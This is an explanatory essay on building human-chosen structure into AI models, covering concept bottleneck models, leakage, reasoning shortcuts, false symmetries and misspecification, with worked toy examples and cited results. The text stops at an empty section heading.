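# Building human-chosen structure into AI models, and what happens when that structure is wrong

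## What it means to build human-chosen structure into a model

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. People choose the network's layout and training examples, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody specifies the steps between input and output. A network can therefore grade arthritis from X-rays quite accurately while the people who trained it cannot tell whether its grades depend on the bones or on some incidental mark on the film.

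Some researchers decide in advance part of how a model gets from input to output. They might require a network to name the colour of a bird's wings before it names the species, or reserve one part of a network for one kind of data. Such a requirement is a structural prior: an assumption about how a task divides into parts, which people build into a model's architecture or training before it learns anything. If each part then does what it is named for, a person can understand the model and correct it. But this is far from guaranteed, because training may produce a network that formally meets the requirement while carrying the useful information by another path, and the people who chose the parts may have been mistaken about the task.

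### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, for every input. Interpreting a network would be easy if each neuron responded to only one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron whose activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. Raising that activation by hand shifts the network's output towards blue-related concepts. Some neurons behave like this, but many others, called polysemantic neurons, respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated.

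Neurons with a single meaning appear to be rare in large language models. Part of the reason seems to be that networks save space by using the same neurons for several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes experiments on very small networks that had to represent, for instance, five features in two dimensions. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, the networks learned to represent more features than they had dimensions. Sparse features seldom occur together, so they can share neurons with little loss of accuracy, but the shared neurons then have no single meaning.

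Post-hoc interpretation means explaining such a network after training, without having constrained how it learned. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept, such as "bone spur", from the network's activations. The network may never have learned the concept in a form that a probe can recover. Even when a probe succeeds, it shows only that the information is present, not that the network's answer depends on it. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that influenced an answer but don't show how the network used them. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues compare them to an estate agent who says that the price of a house comes from the roof and the backyard without saying how. Researchers can learn more by altering activations and measuring how the output changes. But these experiments yield very fine-grained findings,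 and Gao, Meng and colleagues observe in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) that such findings are hard to assemble into an account of the whole model.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained on human-chosen concepts with probes that looked for the same concepts in ordinary networks. On attributes of birds, the probes were wrong about 9% of the time and the concept-trained networks about 3%. On features of knee X-rays, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the concept-trained networks. So if we already know which concepts practitioners use, training a network on them works better than trying to find them in it later. The comparison doesn't cover cases where nobody knows the right concepts.

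Gao and colleagues offer a useful test for whether a model is interpretable by design. The model's readable parts must be used to compute its output, so that changing one of them changes the answer.

### Named concepts, modules and routing

Designers have imposed structure in three main ways. One is to use named concepts, where the model must first assess a list of features that people recognise and then base its answer on them. A birdwatcher does the same when noting black wings and a hooked beak before naming the species.

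Designers can divide a model's work among modules, each with an assigned job. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, built a system that answers questions about pictures. It uses a grammar parser to lay out a small network for each question. For "what color is the cat?", a module called attend[cat] produces a heat map that should be high where the cat is, and classify[color] takes the picture and the heat map and returns a colour. The system uses the same attend[cat] module for "where is the cat?". All the modules learn together from questions, pictures and answers, and the training data doesn't mark where the cats are. Each module is supposed to learn its job from its place in the layout, but whether it does has to be tested.

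Routing is the rule that determines which part of a network processes an input, or which part a training example can change. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks. Training uses the gradient to compute how each example should adjust every weight. In gradient routing, developers mask some of these adjustments so that chosen data change only chosen parts of the network. For example, they could let cookery texts update only one block of weights, in the hope that whatever the model learns about cookery ends up there, where they can later remove it.

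These designs differ in how much meaning people supply. Designers who give the model a list of concepts decide what each part stands for. If they instead require few connections or separate blocks, they decide only the model's form, and someone has to find out afterwards what each part represents. Barez and colleagues think that specifying only the form may be better for safety, because a concept list can contain only what its writers thought of, and the worrying failures are often ones nobody foresaw.

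### The concept bottleneck model, step by step

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of human-named concepts and then predicts its answer from them. The idea is older, but Koh and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses. Their bird data contain 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Write *x* for a photograph, *c* for its true attributes and *y* for its species. The model has two pieces:

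1. An encoder *g* takes the photograph and outputs one number per concept, *ĉ = g(x)*.
2. A predictor *f* takes those numbers, and nothing else, and outputs a species, *ŷ = f(ĉ)*.

The whole model is therefore *ŷ = f(g(x))*. Any information from the photograph must pass through the 112 numbers to affect the answer, hence the name "bottleneck". A designer can turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match its concept.

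Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is and that the procedure tries to reduce. Here there are two. The concept loss compares *ĉ* with the true concepts *c*, and the task loss compares *ŷ* with the true answer *y*. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways. In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts while *f* separately learns to predict the species from the *true* concepts; the two meet only when the model goes into use, and *f* then has to work with *g*'s imperfect predictions. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from what *g* outputs, mistakes included. In joint training both learn at once, by minimising

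task loss + *λ* × concept loss,

where *λ* sets how much the concepts matter. As *λ* shrinks towards zero the concept labels stop having any effect and an ordinary network remains. As it grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training.

The choice matters more than it may seem. These are the errors on the two tasks, the second of which was to grade the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays by way of ten clinical concepts:

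| Training | Bird species, share wrong | Knee grade, root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the bird task but not on the knee task. Joint training, which lets the task loss change the concept numbers, recovered most of the lost accuracy. That gain may have come from concept numbers shifting to suit the task, in which case they may no longer mean only what their labels say.

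An intervention replaces a model's predicted concept value with another, usually the correct one, and recomputes the answer. If a radiologist sees that a predicted bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can correct that value and rerun *f*, which may change the grade. Correcting just two concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, which makes sense because its *f* had learned from true values. In a joint model with a very small *λ*, correct values made the answers slightly worse. Its concept neurons had drifted away from their labels, so correct values were the wrong input for its *f*.

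An intervention changes a value inside the model and does not show what causes what in the world. Koh and colleagues imagine a case where swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still make its arthritis grade more accurate, although making a patient's knee swell would not cause arthritis.

Developers have since carried the design over to language models, Steerling-8B among them.

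### Faithfulness and leakage

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their hypothetical example, an explanation system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. So neither user satisfaction nor user performance can establish faithfulness.

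Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree instead of all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere, so researchers should ask how faithful it is for a given model and set of inputs.

A concept bottleneck model's answer depends only on the listed numbers, which makes the model appear faithful by construction, but those numbers can carry more information than their names suggest. Leakage is information that a concept's internal representation carries beyond what the concept's true value conveys. A bone spur is either there or not, but the model's score for it might be 0.81 in one image and 0.83 in another, and *f* can learn to use the difference for an unrelated purpose. A side channel is any path by which information reaches the answer without passing through the named concepts or modules. Designers sometimes add one to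 recover accuracy, but Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can then cleanly correct a single concept, since the other path may carry the same concept in another form.

### Four ways for the structure to be wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the structure people built into a model and the structure of the task. It comes in at least four kinds, which need different remedies.

A concept set may be incomplete, meaning that it omits something the answer depends on. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gives the example of a model that lacks the concept "scales" and so cannot reach "reptile" through its named concepts. A set is complete if, once all the concepts are known, the image adds almost no information about the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks real datasets rarely meet this condition, because annotation is expensive and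 nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. The model must then either lose accuracy or get the missing information through leakage or a side channel, and Espinosa Zarlenga defends a controlled form of leakage as the better option.

The labels may be wrong. The attributes in the bird data were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. This removes many careless errors but mislabels any crow whose wings really are another colour. They say their intervention results on birds are optimistic for this reason, and because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

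People may also assume the wrong relation between the parts. The basic design predicts every concept separately, as if each were independent of the others given the image. But black wings are also dark, so if a model has missed both concepts and a user corrects only "black" to yes, "dark" stays at no and *f* receives a combination that no bird has. In the bird experiments, the remedy was to put all the wing colours in one group and replace them together. Later designs, which Barez and colleagues survey, learn from data how the concepts depend on one another.

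Finally, the task may not divide that way at all. In the module networks, the division comes from a grammar parser, which reduces both "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" to the same plan, what(fly), even though the right answers are "kite" and "kites". Andreas and colleagues handled this by adding a second network that reads the whole question and contributes to the answer, which is in effect a side channel. Sometimes the parser fails outright. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) tried it on more complicated questions and found that for many of them it fell back on a bare "what thing", after which the assembled network "will not respect the structure of the question at all". More or better modules would not have helped, because the plan for combining them was wrong.

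### Whether to build structure in at all

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for constrained models. In high-stakes decisions, she holds, people should use a model that they can understand whenever possible, and should not settle for a black box with an explanation attached. Her central argument is short. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would *be* a readable version of it, and nobody would need the original. So every separate explanation is wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model that approximated its scores, found that their model used race, and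 concluded that COMPAS did too. That does not follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so an approximation can reproduce the scores from different ingredients. (Rudin does not conclude that COMPAS is fair. With a secret formula, it is hard to tell.)

Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but being able to read the results helped researchers find faults in the data, and fixing those faults helped much more. This is good evidence for tables with meaningful columns, but weaker evidence for images. Rudin and colleagues list the concept bottleneck among the computer vision methods that sacrifice no accuracy. The knee results support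 this, but on birds the best bottleneck still made more errors than the ordinary network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an unsolved question whether researchers can train networks that are interpretable by default with little loss of performance.

Jacovi and Goldberg respond directly to Rudin, arguing that "inherently interpretable" is a claim like any other and that a model described this way should face the same tests as a post-hoc explanation. They cite attention as a precedent, a component of language models that many researchers considered self-explanatory until later experiments cast doubt on that view.

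Richard Sutton objects more broadly, to building in human knowledge of any kind. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", and he describes a pattern that recurs across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build in what they know about a domain, this helps for a while, progress levels off, and the breakthrough then comes from general methods that use far more computation. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, whereas most researchers had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same pattern occurred in Go about twenty years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision.

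This has already happened once to concept-based models, when versions from around 2009 for recognising faces and animals lost out to networks that went straight from image to answer. But Sutton's argument is about performance. A hospital that wants to see and correct a model's reasoning could accept the argument and still think that ability worth losing a point or two of accuracy. The winning methods also keep some human choices. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. On this reading, experience counts against building in detailed knowledge of content, such as a list of 112 bird attributes.

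In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in February 2026, Thomas McGrath proposes examining what a model is about to learn from each example and choosing which part to keep. His illustration is a text that does basic arithmetic in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split the proposed weight update into labelled components, so developers could accept the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech. McGrath argues that this hard-wires no preconceptions into the model and is therefore "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson". He names gradient routing as one of the inspirations.

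He acknowledges that if developers delete the pirate component from every update while the data continue to reward pirate speech, the model will learn to express it another way. His principle is therefore to avoid working against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. He reports that some methods have held up so far in the company's own experiments, though much of the supporting work was still to come when the essay appeared. He also concedes that using tools during training makes them less reliable as an independent check on the result. He suggests keeping a different set of tools for testing, but calls this solution hypothetical.

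Goodfire's proposal can still build in the wrong structure, but the human assumption is now in the labels on the components of an update. If the component labelled "pirate" also carries something the arithmetic needs, declining that component removes that as well.

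## What can be proved about leaks and mistaken constraints

A labeled part of a weight update can contain more than its label suggests, and so can a labeled concept. For concept models, researchers can state the problem exactly and, in small cases, work out the consequences by hand. Proofs can show that a design permits a failure, or makes one unavoidable, however much data people collect, but they are much less useful for showing how often the failure happens.

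### Measuring leakage in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty, called entropy and written *H*, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. The mutual information between two quantities, *I(A; B)*, is the number of bits by which learning *A* reduces uncertainty about *B* on average. It is zero when *A* and *B* are unrelated.

A good concept should carry information about the answer, since that is why people chose it. Black wings really do narrow down the species. Leakage is therefore an excess over what the true concept would carry. Write *cᵢ* for the true value of a concept, *ĉᵢ* for the model's representation of it and *y* for the correct answer. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms:

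- In task leakage, *I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)*. The representation carries more information about the answer than the true concept does.
- In inter-concept leakage, *I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)*. The representation of one concept carries more information about another concept than the true values would.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) turns these inequalities into scores between 0 and 1. The task leakage score is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side, divided by *H(y)*, the total uncertainty about the answer. A negative difference counts as zero, because a representation that carries less than the true concept indicates poor learning, not leakage. The inter-concept score compares the relation between two learned representations with the relation between the two true concepts.

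A toy case shows how much can go wrong while every ordinary check looks fine. Suppose *y = a AND b*, where *a* and *b* are independent fair coins, and the concept list contains only *a*. (Parisini and colleagues give a clinical equivalent, in which a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list.) A model that receives only the true value of *a* can be right at most 75% of the time. When *a* is 0, *y* is always 0, but when *a* is 1, *y* equals *b*, which the model doesn't receive, so any guess is wrong half the time.

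Now suppose the encoder outputs a score for *a* instead of a yes or no, and the predictor outputs 1 whenever the score is above 0.75.

| *a* | *b* | Correct *y* | Score for *a* | Answer from the score | Answer after a user sets *a* to its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The score predicts *a* perfectly with a cut-off at 0.5 and *y* perfectly with a cut-off at 0.75, so concept accuracy and task accuracy are both 100%. But if a user sets *a* to its true value, the score in the third row goes from 0.6 to 1, the answer flips, and accuracy falls to 75%. The model already had *a* right, so the user's change corrected nothing and erased the value of *b* from the score.

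The uncertainty about *y* is 0.81 bits, because *y* is 1 only a quarter of the time. The true value of *a* removes 0.31 bits and the score removes all 0.81. Task leakage is therefore half a bit, or 0.62 on Parisini and colleagues' scale. Half a bit is also exactly the uncertainty about *y* that remains once *a* is known, which is the information the concept list left out. If *b* were on the list as a second concept, the same scores would also show half a bit of inter-concept leakage, because the score for *a* reveals *b* in half of all cases even though the true values of *a* and *b* are unrelated.

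Accuracy can fall further. Suppose *b* is 1 nine times in ten, so that a model given only the true *a* could reach 95%. Suppose also that the encoder swaps its two high scores, giving 0.9 for *b* = 0 and 0.6 for *b* = 1, and that the predictor answers 1 only for scores between 0.5 and 0.75. This model is also perfect on both checks, but setting *a* to 1 now makes it answer 0, and accuracy drops to 55%.

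Training harder on the concept does not, in principle, rule out leaks. Scores of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99 give a concept loss close to zero but still separate the three cases, as long as the predictor can use a difference of 0.01.

Scores that examine one concept at a time can also miss a leak. Suppose the leaked information is a bit *b*, and *r* is an unrelated bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, such as whether a bird faces left or right. One representation could encode *r* and another could encode *r XOR b*, which is 1 when exactly one of *r* and *b* is 1. Neither representation alone gives any information about *b*, but the two together determine it. Detecting this leak requires measuring the representations jointly, which becomes harder as their number grows.

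### Why predicting a concept does not exclude everything else

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards each unit for making its concept predictable, which amounts to raising *I(zⱼ; cⱼ)*, where *zⱼ* is the unit's activation. No term in the objective penalises other information in the unit. In statistical terms, training makes the unit sufficient for its concept but not minimal. A unit could even encode the entire photograph and still meet its concept objective perfectly, since the photograph determines whether the wings are black.

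This claim about the objective is correct for any dataset, but it covers only what training permits. Whether training also encourages what it permits depends on the concept list. When the list is incomplete, the task loss does encourage it, as in the AND example.

Minimal concept bottleneck models add the missing term, a penalty on *I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ)*, which is the information that a unit carries about the input *x* beyond what the concept conveys. Nobody can compute this directly for a large network, so a small extra component predicts each activation from the true concept, and training penalises the mismatch. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the activation towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, regardless of the rest of the image. It also adds random noise so that small deviations from these values cannot carry much information. A weight, *γ*, sets the strength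 of the pull.

If the penalty reached zero, each activation would depend only on its concept and could be replaced without affecting anything else. Interventions would also have a definite target value. Many ordinary bottleneck models lack one because they turn activations into probabilities with a function that reaches 0 or 1 only at infinity, so no finite activation represents "certainly present". Koh and colleagues used the 5th and 95th percentiles of each unit's activations instead. Almudévar and colleagues object that this ignores how the activations are distributed for each value of the concept.

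In the AND example, a strong enough penalty would push the scores 0.6 and 0.9 together, and accuracy would fall to 75%. Better training could not prevent this drop. In one test, models had to identify an object's shape from listed concepts that were poor clues to it. An ordinary bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, which alone shows that its units carried information beyond their concepts. Adding the penalty at low, medium and high strength reduced accuracy to 92.7%, 46.0% and 24.9%.

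Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a fall should not count against their method, because it shows that the predictions rely less on unlisted information. This is reasonable if the goal is a truthful explanation. A hospital might disagree, and Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that most users would when he defends what he calls benign leakage.

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the predictor is a cruder remedy with the same drawback. Parisini and colleagues treat the model as free of leakage by construction when the encoder and predictor are also trained independently.

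### When the labels fit and the concepts are wrong

In all of these cases, the unit for *a* at least predicts *a*. If nobody labels the concepts, the unit can fail to do even that, and rounding does not prevent this.

Suppose the designers build in the rule *y = a XOR b*, with both concepts on the list, and the network learns from images and values of *y* alone. Inverting both inputs leaves XOR unchanged, so a network that gets both *a* and *b* backwards is still right about *y* every time, and no number of further examples would expose the mistake.

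*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies neuro-symbolic predictors, in which a neural network extracts concepts and a logical rule supplied by people derives the answer. Such a model takes a "reasoning shortcut" when it fits the labels as well as any model could but uses concepts that do not match the true ones. In one example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will still stop the car whenever it should. But if engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on even when there are pedestrians in the road.

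Their main theorem counts the shortcuts. A table can list, for each true combination of concepts, the combination that the network outputs. The table fits if the rule turns every output into the correct label. In two-bit XOR, 00 and 11 share one label, and 01 and 10 share the other. Each of the four true combinations can therefore go to either of two outputs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 fitting tables. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) work through this case in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* and note that 15 of the 16 are wrong. The number grows quickly because *M* combinations that share a label contribute a factor of *M* to the power *M*. Three-bit XOR has four combinations per label, which gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 fitting tables.

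The count assumes that the input determines the true concepts, that each combination of concepts has exactly one label, that the rule is correct, and that the network is flexible enough to learn any table. The assumption that the rule is correct is the troubling one, because it means that people can supply a true structure and still get meaningless parts. The XOR rule correctly describes how *a* and *b* combine, but it does not determine which features of the image they stand for.

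More supervision or a less flexible network reduces the number of tables that fit. If the network must also predict *a AND b* correctly, it has to distinguish 11 from 00, and only 4 of the 16 tables still fit (the wrong ones confuse 01 with 10). If the network must instead classify each bit separately, using the same rule for both, only the correct table and the one that inverts both bits remain. With three bits, the same restriction removes every shortcut, because inverting all three changes the answer.

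Marconato and colleagues tested three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on three-bit XOR, with all eight bit combinations in the training data. For each kind, they kept 30 training runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly, and every one of these runs had learned a shortcut. When they made the models treat the concepts separately, no run learned a shortcut.

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. If people label every concept in every combination, only the correct table fits, but real annotation is less complete. On driving scenes with 21 concepts, one model's F1 score (out of 100) was 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Concept bottleneck models normally come with such labels, which protect them from the worst shortcuts, but Marconato and colleagues expect shortcuts in these models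 too when labels are scarce.

The survey by Marconato and colleagues gives two conditions under which answer labels alone determine the concepts, so that every best-fitting model has the right ones. First, no wrong table may fit the labels. Second, when the network splits its probability between two concept combinations that imply different answers, the rule must give its top answer less confidence than the higher of the two confidences it would give for each combination alone.

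An earlier theorem covers the case where there are no labels. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) considered models that must discover the separate factors behind a set of data, such as an object's size and position. They proved that if the factors are independent and vary continuously, and there are no restrictions on the model or the data, infinitely many other sets of factors would generate data with exactly the same distribution. In these other sets, each factor depends on all the true ones. For example, if two independent factors both follow the standard bell curve, then their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow the same curve, so the original pair cannot be identified from the data.

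Both proofs transform the hidden quantities in a way that leaves everything observable unchanged. Locatello and colleagues use only the inputs, so a continuous range of transformations remains possible. Marconato and colleagues use discrete concepts, which need not be independent, and add labels and a rule, which leaves only a finite list of tables and mixtures of them. The theorems don't rule out learning good concepts, but they imply that something other than fit has to pick them out, such as concept labels, a second task, or a restriction on the network that happens to suit the problem.

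### What a false symmetry costs

The XOR rule is true and too weak to fix the meaning of its parts. A constraint can also be strong and false.

Designers often build symmetries into networks. A reflected cat is still a cat, so a network that has to treat an image and its mirror image alike can learn to recognise cats from fewer examples. The same constraint causes errors in a network that reads letters, because the mirror image of "b" is "d" and the network must give both the same answer. If the two letters are equally common, the network misreads half of them. If "d" is three times as common, the network does best by answering "d" every time, which misreads every "b", or a quarter of the two letters combined.

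Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove the general version. Inputs that the symmetry turns into one another form a group. The model has to give the whole group one label, so the best it can do is choose the most common label and get the rest wrong. Adding up these unavoidable mistakes over all groups gives a lower bound on the error. This bound does not depend on the number of training examples. When the output is a quantity instead of a label, the best single output is the group's average, and the squared error is at least the variance within the group. For example, if an image should give 2 and its mirror image 6, the best single output is 4, with a squared error of 4. They prove a similar bound for models whose output has to change along with the input, such as a robot controller that must reverse its action when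 the scene is reversed.

The 75% ceiling in the AND example comes from the same calculation. A strict bottleneck that lists only *a* puts every input with *a* = 1 into one group, and half of that group gets the wrong answer. So an omitted concept and a false symmetry cause errors in the same way, by making the model give one answer to inputs that need different ones.

The bound assumes that the model could otherwise represent any function, that test data resemble training data, and that researchers know how common each input is. Wang and colleagues tested it on printed digits, using a network that ignores quarter-turns and reflections. An upside-down 6 is a 9, so the bound is 50% accuracy on each of those digits and 90% overall. The network reached 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary one, and got 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s right. It slightly exceeded the bound, probably because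 in some typefaces a rotated 9 is not quite a 6. This does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that the bound may not hold for real data, where few symmetries are exact.

Sometimes a symmetry turns real inputs into ones that never occur, such as a mirror-image 4. The bound is then zero, and the constraint may help or hurt. Wang and colleagues construct a case where it hurts, using four points that lie above or below a flat plane. The labels depend only on which side the points are on, so a linear classifier can separate them. A linear classifier that must ignore the side is left with an XOR pattern and can get at most three of the four right. In a robot sorting task with this type of mismatch, a network with built-in reflection symmetry succeeded 71.5% of the time, and an ordinary network succeeded 99.5% of the time.

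### Ten copies of one clue

A false assumption about how pieces of evidence are related can distort a model's confidence without changing any of its answers, so it can be harder to notice than a false symmetry, which produces wrong answers.

Suppose there are two equally likely answers and a clue that points to the right one 60% of the time. A model receives ten copies of this clue. The copies always agree, so they carry no more information than one, and the right level of confidence is 60%. A model that treats them as independent raises the odds of 1.5 to 1 to the tenth power, which gives about 58 to 1. It therefore assigns a probability of 98% to an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

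This model gives the same answers as one that counts the clue once, so an accuracy test would not detect the repeated counting. But if a separate clue that is right 90% of the time points the other way, confidence in the first answer should fall to 14%, while the model's confidence stays at 86%.

This mistake is easy to make with concept lists because people tend to write down overlapping attributes, such as black wings and dark wings. If a list contains ten copies of the same concept, a predictor that learns its own weights can compensate by giving each copy a tenth of the weight, but a predictor with a fixed rule for combining evidence cannot.

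More data does not always expose a wrong assumption. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every hypothesis in the model and updates it on the evidence, but updating can't give probability to a hypothesis the model leaves out. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) considers the case where every hypothesis in the model is false. For independent observations from a fixed source, and under some technical conditions, the probability concentrates on the hypotheses in the model that are closest to the truth. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the truth would.

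For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a model allows only two values for that rate, 30% and 50%, and starts by giving them equal probability. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 50% are about 29 million to 1. The model now gives nearly all its probability to a false value, and further tosses will tend to increase that probability.

Kleijn and van der Vaart extended this work in two papers, one (2006) on models with infinitely many parameters and another (2012), *The Bernstein-Von-Mises Theorem under Misspecification*, on well-behaved models with finitely many. In the finite case, the final probabilities form a narrow bell curve around the closest hypothesis, but the curve's width generally doesn't match the real uncertainty. For example, if each observation appears in the data ten times and the model treats every copy as new, its stated margin of error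 will be about a third of the correct one.

Not every mistaken structure produces overconfidence. In the AND example, when *a* is 1, the closest answer a strict bottleneck can give is "*y* is 1 with probability one half", which is calibrated but vague. But closeness here is measured by how well the model predicts the labels, and the leaky score predicts *y* better than a strict reading of *a*. If training can choose between the two, a search for the best fit leads to the leak.

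### What loosening a constraint buys and costs

Designers who are unsure of a constraint can turn it into a penalty, which the model may violate at a price. Return to the letters, and let a network output a number that should be 1 for "b" and 0 for "d". Call its two outputs *p* and *q*. With the letters equally common and a penalty of weight *μ* on the difference between an image and its mirror image, training minimises

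½(*p* − 1)² + ½*q*² + *μ*(*p* − *q*)².

The best outputs are ½ ± ½ ÷ (1 + 4*μ*), which gives 0.75 and 0.25 at *μ* = 0.25, and 0.512 and 0.488 at *μ* = 10. Any finite penalty leaves the outputs for the two letters on the correct sides of one half, whereas the strict constraint makes their outputs identical. With little data, noise would hide a gap as small as the second one, but enough data can reveal it. The softer constraint therefore replaces an unavoidable error with low confidence.

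The Bayesian version of softening gives an unlikely hypothesis a small probability instead of none. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the data. If the coin model had instead given the true figure of 60% a starting probability of one in a million, that hypothesis would typically have needed about 650 tosses to become as probable as the 50% hypothesis.

The survey by Marconato and colleagues compares logical rules that designers build into a model's final layer with rules that act only as a penalty during training. A strict probabilistic layer guarantees zero probability for any answer that contradicts the rule, whatever the input. With a penalty, the rule plays no part once training ends, so the model may contradict it on new inputs even if it never did so on the training data.

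This is a serious loss for a rule about stopping for pedestrians, though the strict version guarantees only that the answer is consistent with the concepts the network outputs. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the car can drive on without breaking the rule. Softening the rule does not help with this problem. According to the survey, a strict probabilistic layer and its penalty counterpart have the same effect on the concept extractor if training reaches the optimum, and they have the same fully definite shortcuts.

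Concept bottleneck models are already soft in this sense, because *λ*, the weight on the concept loss, controls how far concepts may drift from their labels. Parisini and colleagues found that raising *λ* reduced leakage in trained models, but only to a minimum above zero. When *λ* was above about 10, either the models learned the task poorly or leakage rose again. If the concept list is incomplete, this softness keeps the model accurate but also makes its explanations incomplete.

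### What is left for experiment

Most of these theorems describe the best possible fit to unlimited data. Real training falls short of this, and it may favour some equally good fits over others. All 16 XOR tables are equally good in theory, but we can't infer from their number how likely training is to produce any one of them.

Trained networks have departed from the simple picture in two ways. Almudévar and colleagues found that ordinary bottleneck models retained information that was useless for the task, which the argument from incentives gives no reason to expect. In one set of computer-generated scenes, the units removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about orientation, which had no bearing on the answer. Their own penalty also did much less on small photographs of everyday objects than its formula implies. At full strength, it cut the leaked share of information about omitted attributes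 only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

The leak is also harder to measure outside the toy cases. Researchers can calculate the mutual information exactly with two coins, but they have to estimate it with continuous activations. A low estimate may mean that little has leaked or that the estimator is weak.

Each theorem's assumptions also need checking against real tasks, where an image may not show every concept and examples with the same concepts may have different answers. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides tasks for testing concept quality in neuro-symbolic models, concept bottleneck models and ordinary networks. Whether half a bit of leakage would mislead a radiologist depends on what she takes a score of 0.6 to mean.

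## Experiments where the right structure is known in advance

When a concept model does badly on real photographs, it is hard to tell whether the concept list is incomplete, the annotators made mistakes, or the architecture is at fault. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models used the bird photographs, whose attributes are noisy, partly missing and partly subjective.

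Researchers can instead invent the task and write the rule that links concepts to labels. They can then leave out or mislabel a concept, keep everything else fixed, and measure the effect. Earlier papers did this on a smaller scale, and other researchers have similarly trained modular networks on known rules.

### Glorps and Drents

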